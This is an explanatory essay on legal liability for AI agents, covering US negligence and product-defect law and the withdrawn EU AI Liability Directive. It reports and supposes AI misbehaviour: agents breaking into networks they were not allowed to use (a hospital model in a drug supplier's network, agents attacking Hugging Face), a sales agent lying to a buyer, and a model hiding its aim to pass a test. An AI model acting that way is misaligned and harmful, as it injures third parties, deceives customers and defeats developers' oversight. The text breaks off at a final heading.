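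A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence. Stanciuc's article similarly describes liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Hawley's earlier description referred to reckless design, which would have required a guiltier state of mind than the bill does for developers, though not for operators. Under a recklessness standard, unlike a negligence standard, a developer that had never thought about the danger would escape liability.

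Negligence is an unusual basis for a serious crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a conviction for making threats because the jury could convict based on what a reasonable person would have understood, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. The Court was interpreting a statute that didn't specify a mental state, so Congress can still choose negligence if it does so clearly. Judges might still read the developer's offence narrowly. They should have less difficulty with the civil half of the bill, which would require only payment.

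OpenAI could plausibly be prosecuted under a law like this for its conduct in July. The company knew that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, and it had left out monitoring that it used elsewhere. The careful developer would very probably escape conviction. It should have known that a model able to repair hospital computers could also break into them, but it had every known safeguard. A court could convict it only by deciding that the one reasonable safeguard was to withhold the model. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the buyer of the crashed car.

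Other proposals could hold even careful developers liable because they don't depend on anyone's state of mind or level of care. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. The harm to the patients who missed their medicines would probably qualify.

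## Negligence: what a careful developer owes

Unless legislators adopt strict liability, most Americans injured by an AI system will have to show that somebody was careless. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Juries get little guidance on what negligence means. Under California's standard instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

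### The Hand formula

Judges and economists have a more exact version, from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to keep it afloat. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the owner should have kept someone aboard depended on the burden of doing so (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

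Few precautions remove a risk completely, so what matters is how much they reduce it. If *P*₁ is the probability of the loss without the precaution and *P*₂ the probability with it, a reasonable person takes the precaution when

*B* < (*P*₁ − *P*₂) × *L*.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss, and a $2 million test would cut the chance to 0.5%. On average the test saves 0.5% of $500 million, or $2.5 million. That is more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the test cost $3 million, skipping it would be reasonable, even if the loss then happened. If no known measure lowers the chance at all, precautions would save nothing, and the developer has breached no duty, however large the loss.

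The careful developer is in that last position, unless withholding the model counts as a precaution, but the hospital group in the warned-deployer case is not. If a week of staff time costs $20,000 and the injuries come to $10 million, the group should have cut off the agent's access as long as this lowered the chance of injury by more than 0.2 percentage points. It almost certainly did, since the developer's letter described the same fault at another customer.

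In real cases nobody knows these probabilities, and Hand didn't put numbers on them either. Lawyers mostly argue about whether a precaution was available and cheap. That would be a promising argument against OpenAI over the July attack, because OpenAI already had programs that read its agents' reasoning, and using them on the evaluations would presumably have cost little. Wood's *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?* treats the attack as a problem of containment and governance rather than a robot rebellion.

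A company that follows industry practice can still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that could have picked up the forecast, even though most other tugs had none either. A court therefore doesn't need a settled norm to decide that a company should have used an obvious safeguard. This partly answers the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argued that the norms of AI are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, an objection Weil (2025) discusses in *The Case for AI Liability*. The decision helps the injured patients less, because the tug owners could have bought radios, whereas nobody sold or had even described a test that would have exposed the model's aim.

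### Whether releasing a model can be careless

The patients' lawyers could argue that releasing the model was itself careless, but Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that a court would consider this. If he ran someone over with his SUV, he writes, the court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He likewise expects courts to examine how a developer tested and safeguarded its model, but not whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a system with poorly understood capabilities and goals. This matters to him because the best available practices may not be good enough, and the responsible course may then be to wait for better ones. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on behavior that current science can't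 predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, and usually say negligence governs only the level of care. But he argues that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk is naturally described as a lack of care in releasing models. He cites two cases in which judges accepted that doing something at all could be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British judge, Lord Reid, wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

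These cases show that Weil's premise is too broad, but they wouldn't help the patients much. A drug that nobody should take is an extreme case, but the hospital model was useful to many customers. In *Bolton*, the cricket club won. A ball had struck a woman on the road outside, but batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in some thirty years, and the judges considered the risk too small to require the club to do more.

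The SUV example also applies less broadly than it seems to. A court would ask whether the driver should have set out with brakes he knew were failing, even though it wouldn't ask whether the trip was worthwhile. Courts seem more willing to review a decision the more specific it is. A jury can easily consider whether a company should have released a certain model after seeing certain test results, but no judge will ask a jury whether the AI industry should exist. OpenAI itself decided in September that the results for GPT-6.1 Astra were not good enough. If it had released that model and somebody had been hurt, the victim's lawyers could have argued that OpenAI should have taken the precaution of withholding it. OpenAI also made a decision about whether to run a model when it resumed its evaluations on July 7, days after agents had taken over an internal service, and that decision looks careless.

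Ramakrishnan adds that social norms allow people to drive for pleasure but don't allow companies to release AI systems that carry a significant risk of dangerous behavior. This is plausible today, though norms may change as agents become common in offices. He also concedes that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury decide whether merely making a product was negligent, because they would rather leave that question to legislators.

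The Hand formula can treat withholding a model as one more precaution. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has run the $2 million test, which leaves a 0.5% chance of a $500 million loss, or an expected loss of $2.5 million. Withholding the model would remove that risk, but also the model's benefits. So releasing it is careless only if those benefits are worth less than $2.5 million in total to its users, the developer and everybody else. A model that keeps the computers of many hospitals running is probably worth far more. A new sales agent that is barely better than the old one might be worth less. Waiting six months would lose less of the model's benefit than withholding it forever, but it would reduce the risk only if somebody invented a better test in the meantime.

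On this reasoning, releasing a model can be negligent even when the developer has taken every other known precaution. But the careful developer's release probably wasn't negligent, because its tests found nothing alarming and the model did a lot of good.

Ramakrishnan reports finding no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's misaligned behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks a company that said it couldn't reduce such a risk, and released the model anyway, would invite punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI gave this answer to the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The careful developer could truthfully give the same answer.

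### Foreseeability

A person can take precautions only against dangers they have some reason to expect. US courts may therefore ask what was foreseeable when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how this would work for physical injuries caused by AI agents.

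The patients might struggle to establish duty because their hospital had no connection to the model. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Arizona and Wisconsin have since stopped considering foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but most states still do.

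Courts are more generous to victims on breach than on proximate cause, since breach does not require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because both created the same range of dangers. Proximate cause requires the injury to be of the same general kind as the danger that made the conduct careless. Juries tend to look more closely at what happened when deciding this, and a victim can lose because the harm came about through a very unexpected chain of events.

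A lot therefore depends on how broadly someone describes the event. The patients would say that an AI agent broke into a computer it had no permission to use, and that people who relied on the computer got hurt. The developer would say that a model which had come to pursue zero open fault reports switched off a machine that handled drug orders. Nobody could have foreseen the event as the developer describes it. A few years ago, a developer might have said the same of the patients' version, but few could honestly say so after the attack on Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed. Courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so each published incident makes the next one of its kind more foreseeable, even if the details are new. Each incident also makes it harder to argue, as in *Palsgraf*, that strangers were outside the zone of danger.

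Abungu wants courts to accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. According to him, Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) also considers it enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. Others are less sure that courts will agree with one another, and two judges could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

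Abungu's main reason is that developers chose to build unpredictable systems. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that AI companies often claim they can't know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Abungu replies that the companies could have used simpler, more transparent models, such as decision trees, but chose neural networks because they perform better. That is a good reason to reject opacity as an excuse. But a decision tree can't repair a hospital's computer systems, so the realistic alternative to an opaque agent is often no agent. His point then becomes another version of the argument that the developer shouldn't have released the model.

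Even a perfectly foreseeable injury doesn't prove negligence. Under the Hand formula, a new report of a break-in may raise everyone's estimate of the probability of injury, but a developer is in breach only if it omitted a precaution that would have lowered that probability. Reports often identify such precautions. When OpenAI explained which monitoring would have caught the July attack, it told every other developer about both a danger and a remedy. A company that ignores both will find it hard to claim that it took reasonable care. The careful developer had adopted every such remedy, so the growing record of incidents would make its accident more foreseeable but would not make the developer negligent.

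### Why defend a rule that lets the careful developer win?

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability prefer something stricter. Ramakrishnan gives what he calls a qualified defense of negligence, partly because it also applies to models that a company only uses internally, models stolen because of poor security, and models that a developer gives away. Product liability might not cover these cases because nobody has sold anything, as with the research model behind most of the July attack, which was never for sale.

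His other main argument concerns benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a company is deciding how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may make the chatbot refuse far too often, because it pays for all of the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Weil has suggested that governments could subsidise AI's benefits and leave liability strict. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change whether the company lets its chatbot answer these questions, since refusing would still save it money.

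This argument is strongest when the same ability helps one person and harms another. It is weaker for misalignment, because nobody benefits when a model breaks into a drug supplier's network. Ramakrishnan largely accepts this, and writes that a carefully drafted strict rule for clear malfunctions would avoid most of his objection. He still prefers negligence for the worst disasters. If a trillion-dollar loss would bankrupt a company, strict liability gives it no financial reason to keep the loss from reaching five trillion dollars. Under negligence, extra precautions might save the company from having to pay.

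*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes strict liability for all AI harms, calling the idea a siren song. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use negligence for some harms and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that, under certain conditions, making a business pay for harm without proof of fault deters better than negligence and gives the business more reason to invent safer technology. That added reason to invent is a serious argument against negligence in the careful developer's case, because the patients needed a new test.

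### The malfunction doctrine

A victim of carelessness may have trouble proving it, because the developer has the evidence and most of the expertise. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and need their cooperation to get access to models. He thinks victims of egregious behavior would usually find enough evidence, but the expense of finding it could reduce their settlements or stop them from suing.

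Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a behavioral malfunction doctrine. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would get the case to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. EU lawmakers once considered a related presumption about causation, but under his doctrine the plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

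Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety, or behavior that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions. The break-in at the drug supplier qualifies under every definition. The used-car agent's lie would qualify too, since a human who told it would have committed fraud, although the buyer's claim would also depend on the new duty that Ramakrishnan proposes for financial losses. A medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis would generally not have malfunctioned. So the doctrine roughly separates many ordinary errors from misalignment without requiring anyone to look inside the model.

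It resembles an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He couldn't say what the staff had done wrong, but the court ruled for him anyway, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless.

One traditional version of the rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this is of little use for AI, because control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones. He prefers a newer version, which applies if accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent.

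Whether a jury can infer negligence just from the harm an AI agent caused depends on how much care reduces the risk and what share of runs come from careful developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer's agent breaks into someone's network once in 100,000 runs, and a careful developer's once in 10 million. If careless and careful developers account for equal numbers of runs, about 99% of break-ins come from the careless ones, and a jury can reasonably infer negligence from a break-in alone. But if careful developers account for 99% of all runs, only about half of break-ins come from careless ones, so the same inference would be wrong about half the time, even though care still reduces the risk a hundredfold.

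Evidence from 2026 suggests that inferring negligence from an accident is fairly reliable for now, since developers could probably have prevented most known incidents with tools they already had. The inference will become less reliable if the industry improves. An accident at a company known to be careful is also weaker evidence of negligence than the same accident at a company that skips tests.

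In the warned-deployer case, the claim against the developer could reach a jury under the doctrine even though the hospital group ignored the letter. The letter would be a good defense, but perhaps not a complete one. The court in *Lance* described a drug company's duty as ranging from warning customers, to warning them more strongly, to taking the drug off the market. If the developer could have cut off the agent's network access remotely, a jury might decide that it should have done so when nobody replied to the letter.

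The doctrine still presumes a human lapse, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. Ramakrishnan reasons that a clear malfunction strongly suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a highly significant risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The careful developer did neither, but a jury that has just heard from the injured patients might still find it negligent and award them damages for a lapse that never happened. Ramakrishnan admits that his doctrine would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice.

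The doctrine improves on ordinary negligence in one respect, because the victim can start from what the model did without having to name an employee's mistake. The developer then has good reason to explain in public how it tested, monitored and released the model, but it does not have to explain how the model acquired its aim.

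## Presumptions of causality in the withdrawn EU AI Liability Directive

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let a jury infer carelessness from what a model did. In 2022 the European Commission proposed nearly the reverse. Victims would have had to prove carelessness, and courts would then have presumed that it had influenced the AI system. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025, but some members of the European Parliament want to bring it back.

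### The proof problem

In most EU countries, a person who sues over someone else's carelessness has to prove a careless act, damage and a causal link between the two. When a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the link is obvious. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) dealt with cases in which an AI system comes between the careless act and the damage. Such systems can be so opaque, complex and autonomous that a victim may find it excessively difficult to prove that a particular human input led to a particular output, such as a decision, a message or a command to another computer.

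Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, gives the example of a bank whose face-recognition software mistakes a customer, Ms Smith, for a robber. The bank freezes her accounts, so she can't pay her bills and loses her home. Only 25% of the images used to train the software showed women, and both the bank and the software company knew this. Even if Ms Smith finds out, she has to show that the shortage of women's faces caused her misidentification. Software trained on balanced images also makes mistakes, and it might have misidentified her too.

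The Commission feared that high costs would stop victims from suing. It also expected national courts and legislators to improvise, which would leave companies facing 27 different sets of rules. It aimed to give victims of AI the same protection as victims of other technologies.

Making causation easier to prove can also affect how companies behave. Suppose that skipping a required test saves a company €1 million and causes an average of €3 million in injuries. If victims can prove the causal link for only a fifth of these losses, the company expects to pay €600,000 and profits from skipping the test. If a presumption raised that share to three fifths, the company would expect to pay €1.8 million, and running the test would be cheaper.

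### What Article 4 presumed

The proposal divided the causal chain into three parts:

fault → output → damage

In Ms Smith's case, the fault is the use of unrepresentative images, the output is the false match, and the damage is the loss of her money and home. Article 4 told courts to presume only the link between fault and output. Three conditions had to hold:

1. The defendant breached a duty of care under EU or national law, and that duty was directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
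2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the output.
3. The output caused the damage.

The claimant had to prove the breach, unless the court could presume it because the defendant had withheld evidence. The claimant also had to prove that the output caused the damage. Hacker expects this to be no harder with AI than with any other machine. Ms Smith, for instance, can point to her frozen accounts. Proof could be harder for a patient who was treated late and might have got worse anyway, but doctors' lawyers were making that argument long before AI.

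The presumption would have applied only if the defendant had broken a rule directly meant to prevent the damage that occurred. An injured person could not have relied on a company's failure to file documents with a regulator, because that rule isn't directly meant to prevent physical injury. As an example of a breach that would have qualified, the European Commission described someone who fails to keep an AI system within its permitted area of operation, after which the system does damage outside that area. The warned-deployer case closely resembles this example, because the developer had told the hospital group by letter to cut the agent's access to outside networks.

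The presumption would have mattered most when the effect of the breach was uncertain. Suppose a company skips a test that had a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous flaw. The victim can't show that the test would probably have prevented the injury. In Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, even 70% might not be enough. Under Article 4, a court that considered it reasonably likely that the omission had influenced the output would have presumed that it did. The company could then have rebutted the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. At 30%, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. But the proposal didn't specify a probability for "reasonably likely", and judges in different countries could easily have disagreed about whether 30% was enough.

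### Different rules for different defendants

For providers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain requirements in the AI Act could trigger the presumption. These requirements concerned the quality of training and testing data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the duty to correct or recall a faulty system. The court also had to consider how the provider had managed risks.

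A deployer of a high-risk system could trigger the presumption by ignoring the instructions for use or feeding the system irrelevant data. In July 2024 the European Commission updated the text to match the final AI Act. The revised *AI Liability Directive* (2024) kept the structure of Article 4 but made failure to monitor the system a separate ground for claims against deployers.

The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. Hacker points out that this could lead to disputes over whether "reasonable access" includes hiring expensive experts.

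For all other AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. The hospital agent may well belong in this group. In the warned-deployer case, a court would probably have declined to apply the presumption. The patients would not have needed it to prove the link, because an agent without access to outside networks could not have broken into the supplier's network.

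Private users had more protection, because the presumption applied to them only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Hacker gives the example of someone who puts an AI lawnmower on a gravel path, where it kicks up a pebble that hits a pedestrian. A person who used the mower as intended would not have faced the presumption.

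None of this helps a claimant who can't prove a breach because the company has all the records. Article 3 would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence if the claim was plausible. A victim could have asked for such an order before suing if the company had already refused a direct request. The court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and to protect trade secrets. If a defendant in a damages suit defied the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question unless it proved otherwise. Such a defendant could therefore have faced two presumptions, one about its breach and one about the effect of that breach.

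Hacker welcomes the disclosure rule but doubts it would have been enough. Companies write the AI Act's required documents for engineers and regulators, so victims would still have had to pay experts to interpret them. The rule also covered only high-risk systems. If the hospital agent was not high-risk, the patients could not have used Article 3 to get the developer's records.

### A skipped test and a careful developer

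Suppose a less careful company had trained the hospital model, the model counted as high-risk, and the law required a test of whether it stayed out of forbidden systems. The company skipped the test to meet a launch date. The model then did the same harm in pursuit of the same aim as in the careful-developer case.

The patients ask for the test records, the company refuses, and a court orders it to hand them over. The records show that the test was skipped. Article 4 did not list a skipped test as a separate breach, so the patients' lawyers would have to argue that the model lacked an appropriate level of robustness, or that the provider had used inadequate test data. The skipped test would be strong evidence for either argument. The court would then decide whether the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the break-in. It would probably find that it was, because the test was meant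 to detect exactly this behavior. The patients would still need ordinary medical evidence that missing their medicines had injured them.

The company could try to rebut the presumption by running the missing test after the accident. A failure would strengthen the patients' case, while a pass would let the company argue that running the test on time would have changed nothing. But a model might pass because it recognised the test and hid its aim, so a more deceptive model could give the company a better defense. A sceptical judge could answer that one late pass does not prove that the omission *could not* have caused the damage.

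In the careful-developer case, the presumption doesn't apply. The developer ran every known test, so there is no breach to link to the output. The patients can prove that the model broke into the network and that the break-in led to their injuries, but the proposal also required a fault, which it described as a "human act or omission".

The claimants' best argument would be that the duty to make a system robust covers the result as well as the effort, so a model that attacks another company's machines is not robust, however hard its developer tried. If a court agreed, the developer would be in breach without having been careless. But the argument would probably fail. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and takes the state of the art into account. As Hacker notes, the proposed directive also left countries free to require negligence in addition to a breach of duty.

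Under Article 4, victims would not have had to explain how a lapse had produced an output. This would have made lawsuits cheaper, but a court could have decided the case of the skipped test without anyone finding out what goal the model was pursuing. The judgment would have given the company a reason to run the test next time, but it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to investigate why the model had acquired a goal involving fault reports, which the other hospitals using it would need to know.

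The buyer of the crashed car might have benefited a little. The proposal covered any damage that national law compensates, including financial loss, but only in claims not based on a contract. The buyer could therefore have used it mainly against the developer of the sales agent, and would still have had to identify a duty meant to protect customers from such losses and prove that the developer had breached it.

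### Too timid or unnecessary

Hacker calls the Commission's approach "half-hearted", largely because victims would still have had to prove fault. Even with full access to the training data, Ms Smith would need an expert to judge whether it was representative, and she would have to pay that expert before knowing whether she had a case.

Hacker also finds a gap in the rule for human oversight. Suppose the bank should have had an employee check each match before freezing an account, but didn't. The bank could easily rebut the presumption by pointing out that the software would have produced the same false match, since the employee would have checked it only afterwards. He would have courts presume that the lack of oversight caused the *damage*. His objection has less force for agents because they act in many steps. Someone who stopped the hospital agent when it first probed the supplier's network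 would have prevented the later commands.

The directive also had a gap for systems that only give advice. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises a passage that excluded damage resulting from a human decision, even if the person had relied on an AI recommendation. People often accept such recommendations without much scrutiny. If the bank's software had only recommended freezing the account and an employee had clicked "approve", Ms Smith might have been unable to use the presumption.

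Hacker would make liability strict for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Providers of systems that rank applicants, such as credit-scoring systems, would face only rebuttable presumptions, because ranking inevitably disadvantages some applicants even when the system works properly. Providers of systems that are not high-risk would also face only rebuttable presumptions. In the careful-developer case, the developer would have to pay the patients if the law classified the hospital agent as high-risk. Otherwise, a court would presume that the developer was at fault, and the developer could rebut this with its test records.

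The European Parliament had asked for strict liability in 2020, at least for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission considered combining it with compulsory insurance, but decided to start by making claims easier to prove and to review the need for strict liability later. Most businesses that responded to its consultation considered strict liability disproportionate. The Commission also reasoned that the AI products that might justify it were "not yet widely available on the market". That was a fair point in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, but it is much weaker now that companies run huge numbers of agents. Countries would have had two years to adopt the rules after the directive took effect, and the review would have come five years after that deadline. If the directive had taken effect in 2025, the review would have been due in about 2032.

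*Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025) reports that technology companies called the proposal unnecessary because the revised Product Liability Directive already covered the issue. That directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault and has presumptions of its own. It does cover much of the issue, including software, but Verfassungsblog points out that it excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used for business. It would not help the buyer of the crashed car, or a company whose database an agent had deleted.

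The Parliament's consumer protection committee sided with the industry and called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the file. In September 2024, by contrast, the Parliament's research service had proposed extending the rules to general-purpose AI and other software, and had discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability.

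### The withdrawal

The Commission announced on February 11, 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) records that the Commission approved the withdrawal on July 16 and published it on October 6.

The Commission's official reason for the withdrawal was "no foreseeable agreement", and it said it would consider making another proposal or taking a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that proposals sometimes got stuck for years and that he doubted this one would make progress in 2025. His doubt had some basis. Sasdelli reports in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that national governments had shown little interest from the start.

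Axel Voss, the centre-right German who was the Parliament's lead negotiator on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He told Euronews that it would lead to a "Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, he blamed industry lobbyists. The governments were already indifferent to the proposal before US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but the announcement came after the summit, which made outside pressure look plausible.

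Voss also warned that 27 different legal systems would now govern AI liability. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued instead that the directive itself would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She was partly right, because the proposal set only a minimum and left each country to define fault and damage, but withdrawing it did not make national laws any more alike.

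In December 2025 the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). The incidents of 2026 reopened the debate. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that lawmakers called for the directive's revival and that the Commission defended its decision. Later in October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

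The phone charger example supports product liability more than it supports reviving this directive. The attack on Hugging Face also does little to show that victims need a presumption of causality, which matters more when a company publishes nothing about an incident. OpenAI itself estimated that better monitoring would have caught the attack in time, and that estimate would be strong evidence of causation in any court.

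### What national courts can still presume

European courts had ways to deal with missing evidence long before the Commission proposed the directive. In *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*, an article on the University of Oxford's law blog, Rimkute argues that courts can reach much the same results without the directive.

In France, a court can presume causation when no other plausible cause exists. For example, if a blood transfusion is the only plausible explanation for a patient's infection, the clinic has to prove that the blood was clean. German courts may presume liability when a product increases the risk of a harm and that harm then occurs. Courts can also infer carelessness from the nature of an accident, such as an exploding bottle. When a party withholds evidence, a court may assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. This resembles the presumption in Article 3.

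Rimkute argues that EU law may even *require* national courts to make such inferences when a company has breached the AI Act. The EU principle of effectiveness bars national rules that make it excessively difficult to enforce rights under EU law. The EU's highest court applied this principle to compensation in two competition cases, *Crehan* and *Manfredi*, although the EU then had no common rules on damages. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. The court held that a rule requiring proof from medical research would undermine EU product liability law, and that judges could rely on circumstantial evidence.

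The argument is plausible but far from certain. The same judgment also rejected rules that treat certain fixed facts as always proving causation, so it supports case-by-case inference better than a standing presumption. The competition cases concerned rights that individuals could already enforce in court, but the AI Act gives individuals few such rights. EU lawmakers have also deferred some of the Act's high-risk duties, so companies currently have fewer duties to breach. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, nevertheless thinks that differences between national laws do not usually lead to massive differences in outcome.

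Some national courts can help the patients in one way that Article 4 would not have, by inferring the fault itself from the accident. The careful developer would then have to produce its test records, and a judge who believed them would have to dismiss the claim.

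## Defect: product liability without proof of fault

A developer can defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care before the accident. Under the strictest form of product liability, a manufacturer is liable however careful it was, as long as the injured person proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. For example, a bakery that sells a cake with broken glass in it is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

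### Three kinds of defect

American lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as glass in a cake, and the manufacturer is liable for it even if it took all possible care. A recipe that calls for cherries with the stones left in has a *design defect*, because every cake made from it can break a tooth. Cakes that contain nuts not mentioned on the label have a *warning defect*.

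Liability is much stricter for manufacturing defects than for defects in design or warnings. In most states, a person who sues over a bad design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. The court compares the cost of that alternative with the safety it would have added, which is close to the Hand formula for negligence. Warning claims similarly depend on which dangers a reasonable company would have foreseen and mentioned. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks the label "strict" is misleading for much of product liability. He suggests that even a manufacturing defect tends in practice to work as conclusive proof that somebody was careless.

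### What counts as a model's design

The careful-developer case closely matches the definition of a manufacturing defect. The developer intended a model that stays out of other companies' machines and took all possible care, but got a model that breaks into them. If a court accepted this argument, the patients could win without any debate about testing.

A unit with a manufacturing defect, though, usually differs from the rest. An investigator can compare the cake that had glass in it with one that didn't. Every copy of the hospital model has the same weights, so the copies at other hospitals have the same aim, which suggests a design defect.

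Products can have a manufacturing defect even when every copy is identical. If a supplier delivers contaminated flour, every cake baked that week may be equally bad, and all of them have a manufacturing defect because the recipe called for clean flour. A court therefore has to decide what counts as a model's recipe. It could be the training process, meaning the data, the rewards and the learning algorithm. The careful developer's model matches that recipe exactly, because the process produced its weights. But if the recipe is the behavior the developer wanted, the model clearly departs from it.

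Courts would probably hesitate to treat the wanted behavior as the design, because almost every design defect would then become a manufacturing defect. A cake with cherry stones in it can still follow the recipe, even though the baker didn't want customers to break their teeth. However, the baker chose the cherries and could have chosen differently, whereas nobody chose the model's weights. A court could compromise by counting only specific instructions as part of the design, such as the rule against touching the supplier's machines.

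If a model is judged against its intended training process, strict liability would, oddly, cover a human mistake but not a dangerous aim that arises without one. Suppose an engineer's typing error gives a model the wrong reward. Training then departs from the intended process, so the developer could be strictly liable. If the process runs exactly as planned and still produces a model with a dangerous aim, the victims have to prove a design defect.

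If the patients have to argue design defect, they have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Different training might have produced a model without this aim, but nobody could have known which change to make. California's rules are more favorable to the patients. Under a standard jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, they would have to prove only that they were harmed and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The developer might succeed, since the model was useful to many hospitals, but it would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

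California also has a second test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Few people expect repair software to break into another company's network. However, California courts reserve this test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and AI agents may not qualify yet.

A failure-to-warn claim would help the patients least, because the developer had warned its customers of the general risk and knew nothing more specific. Courts often presume that people would have followed a proper warning, because it is hard to prove that they would have. But in the warned-deployer case, the hospital group received a very specific warning and ignored it.

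### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

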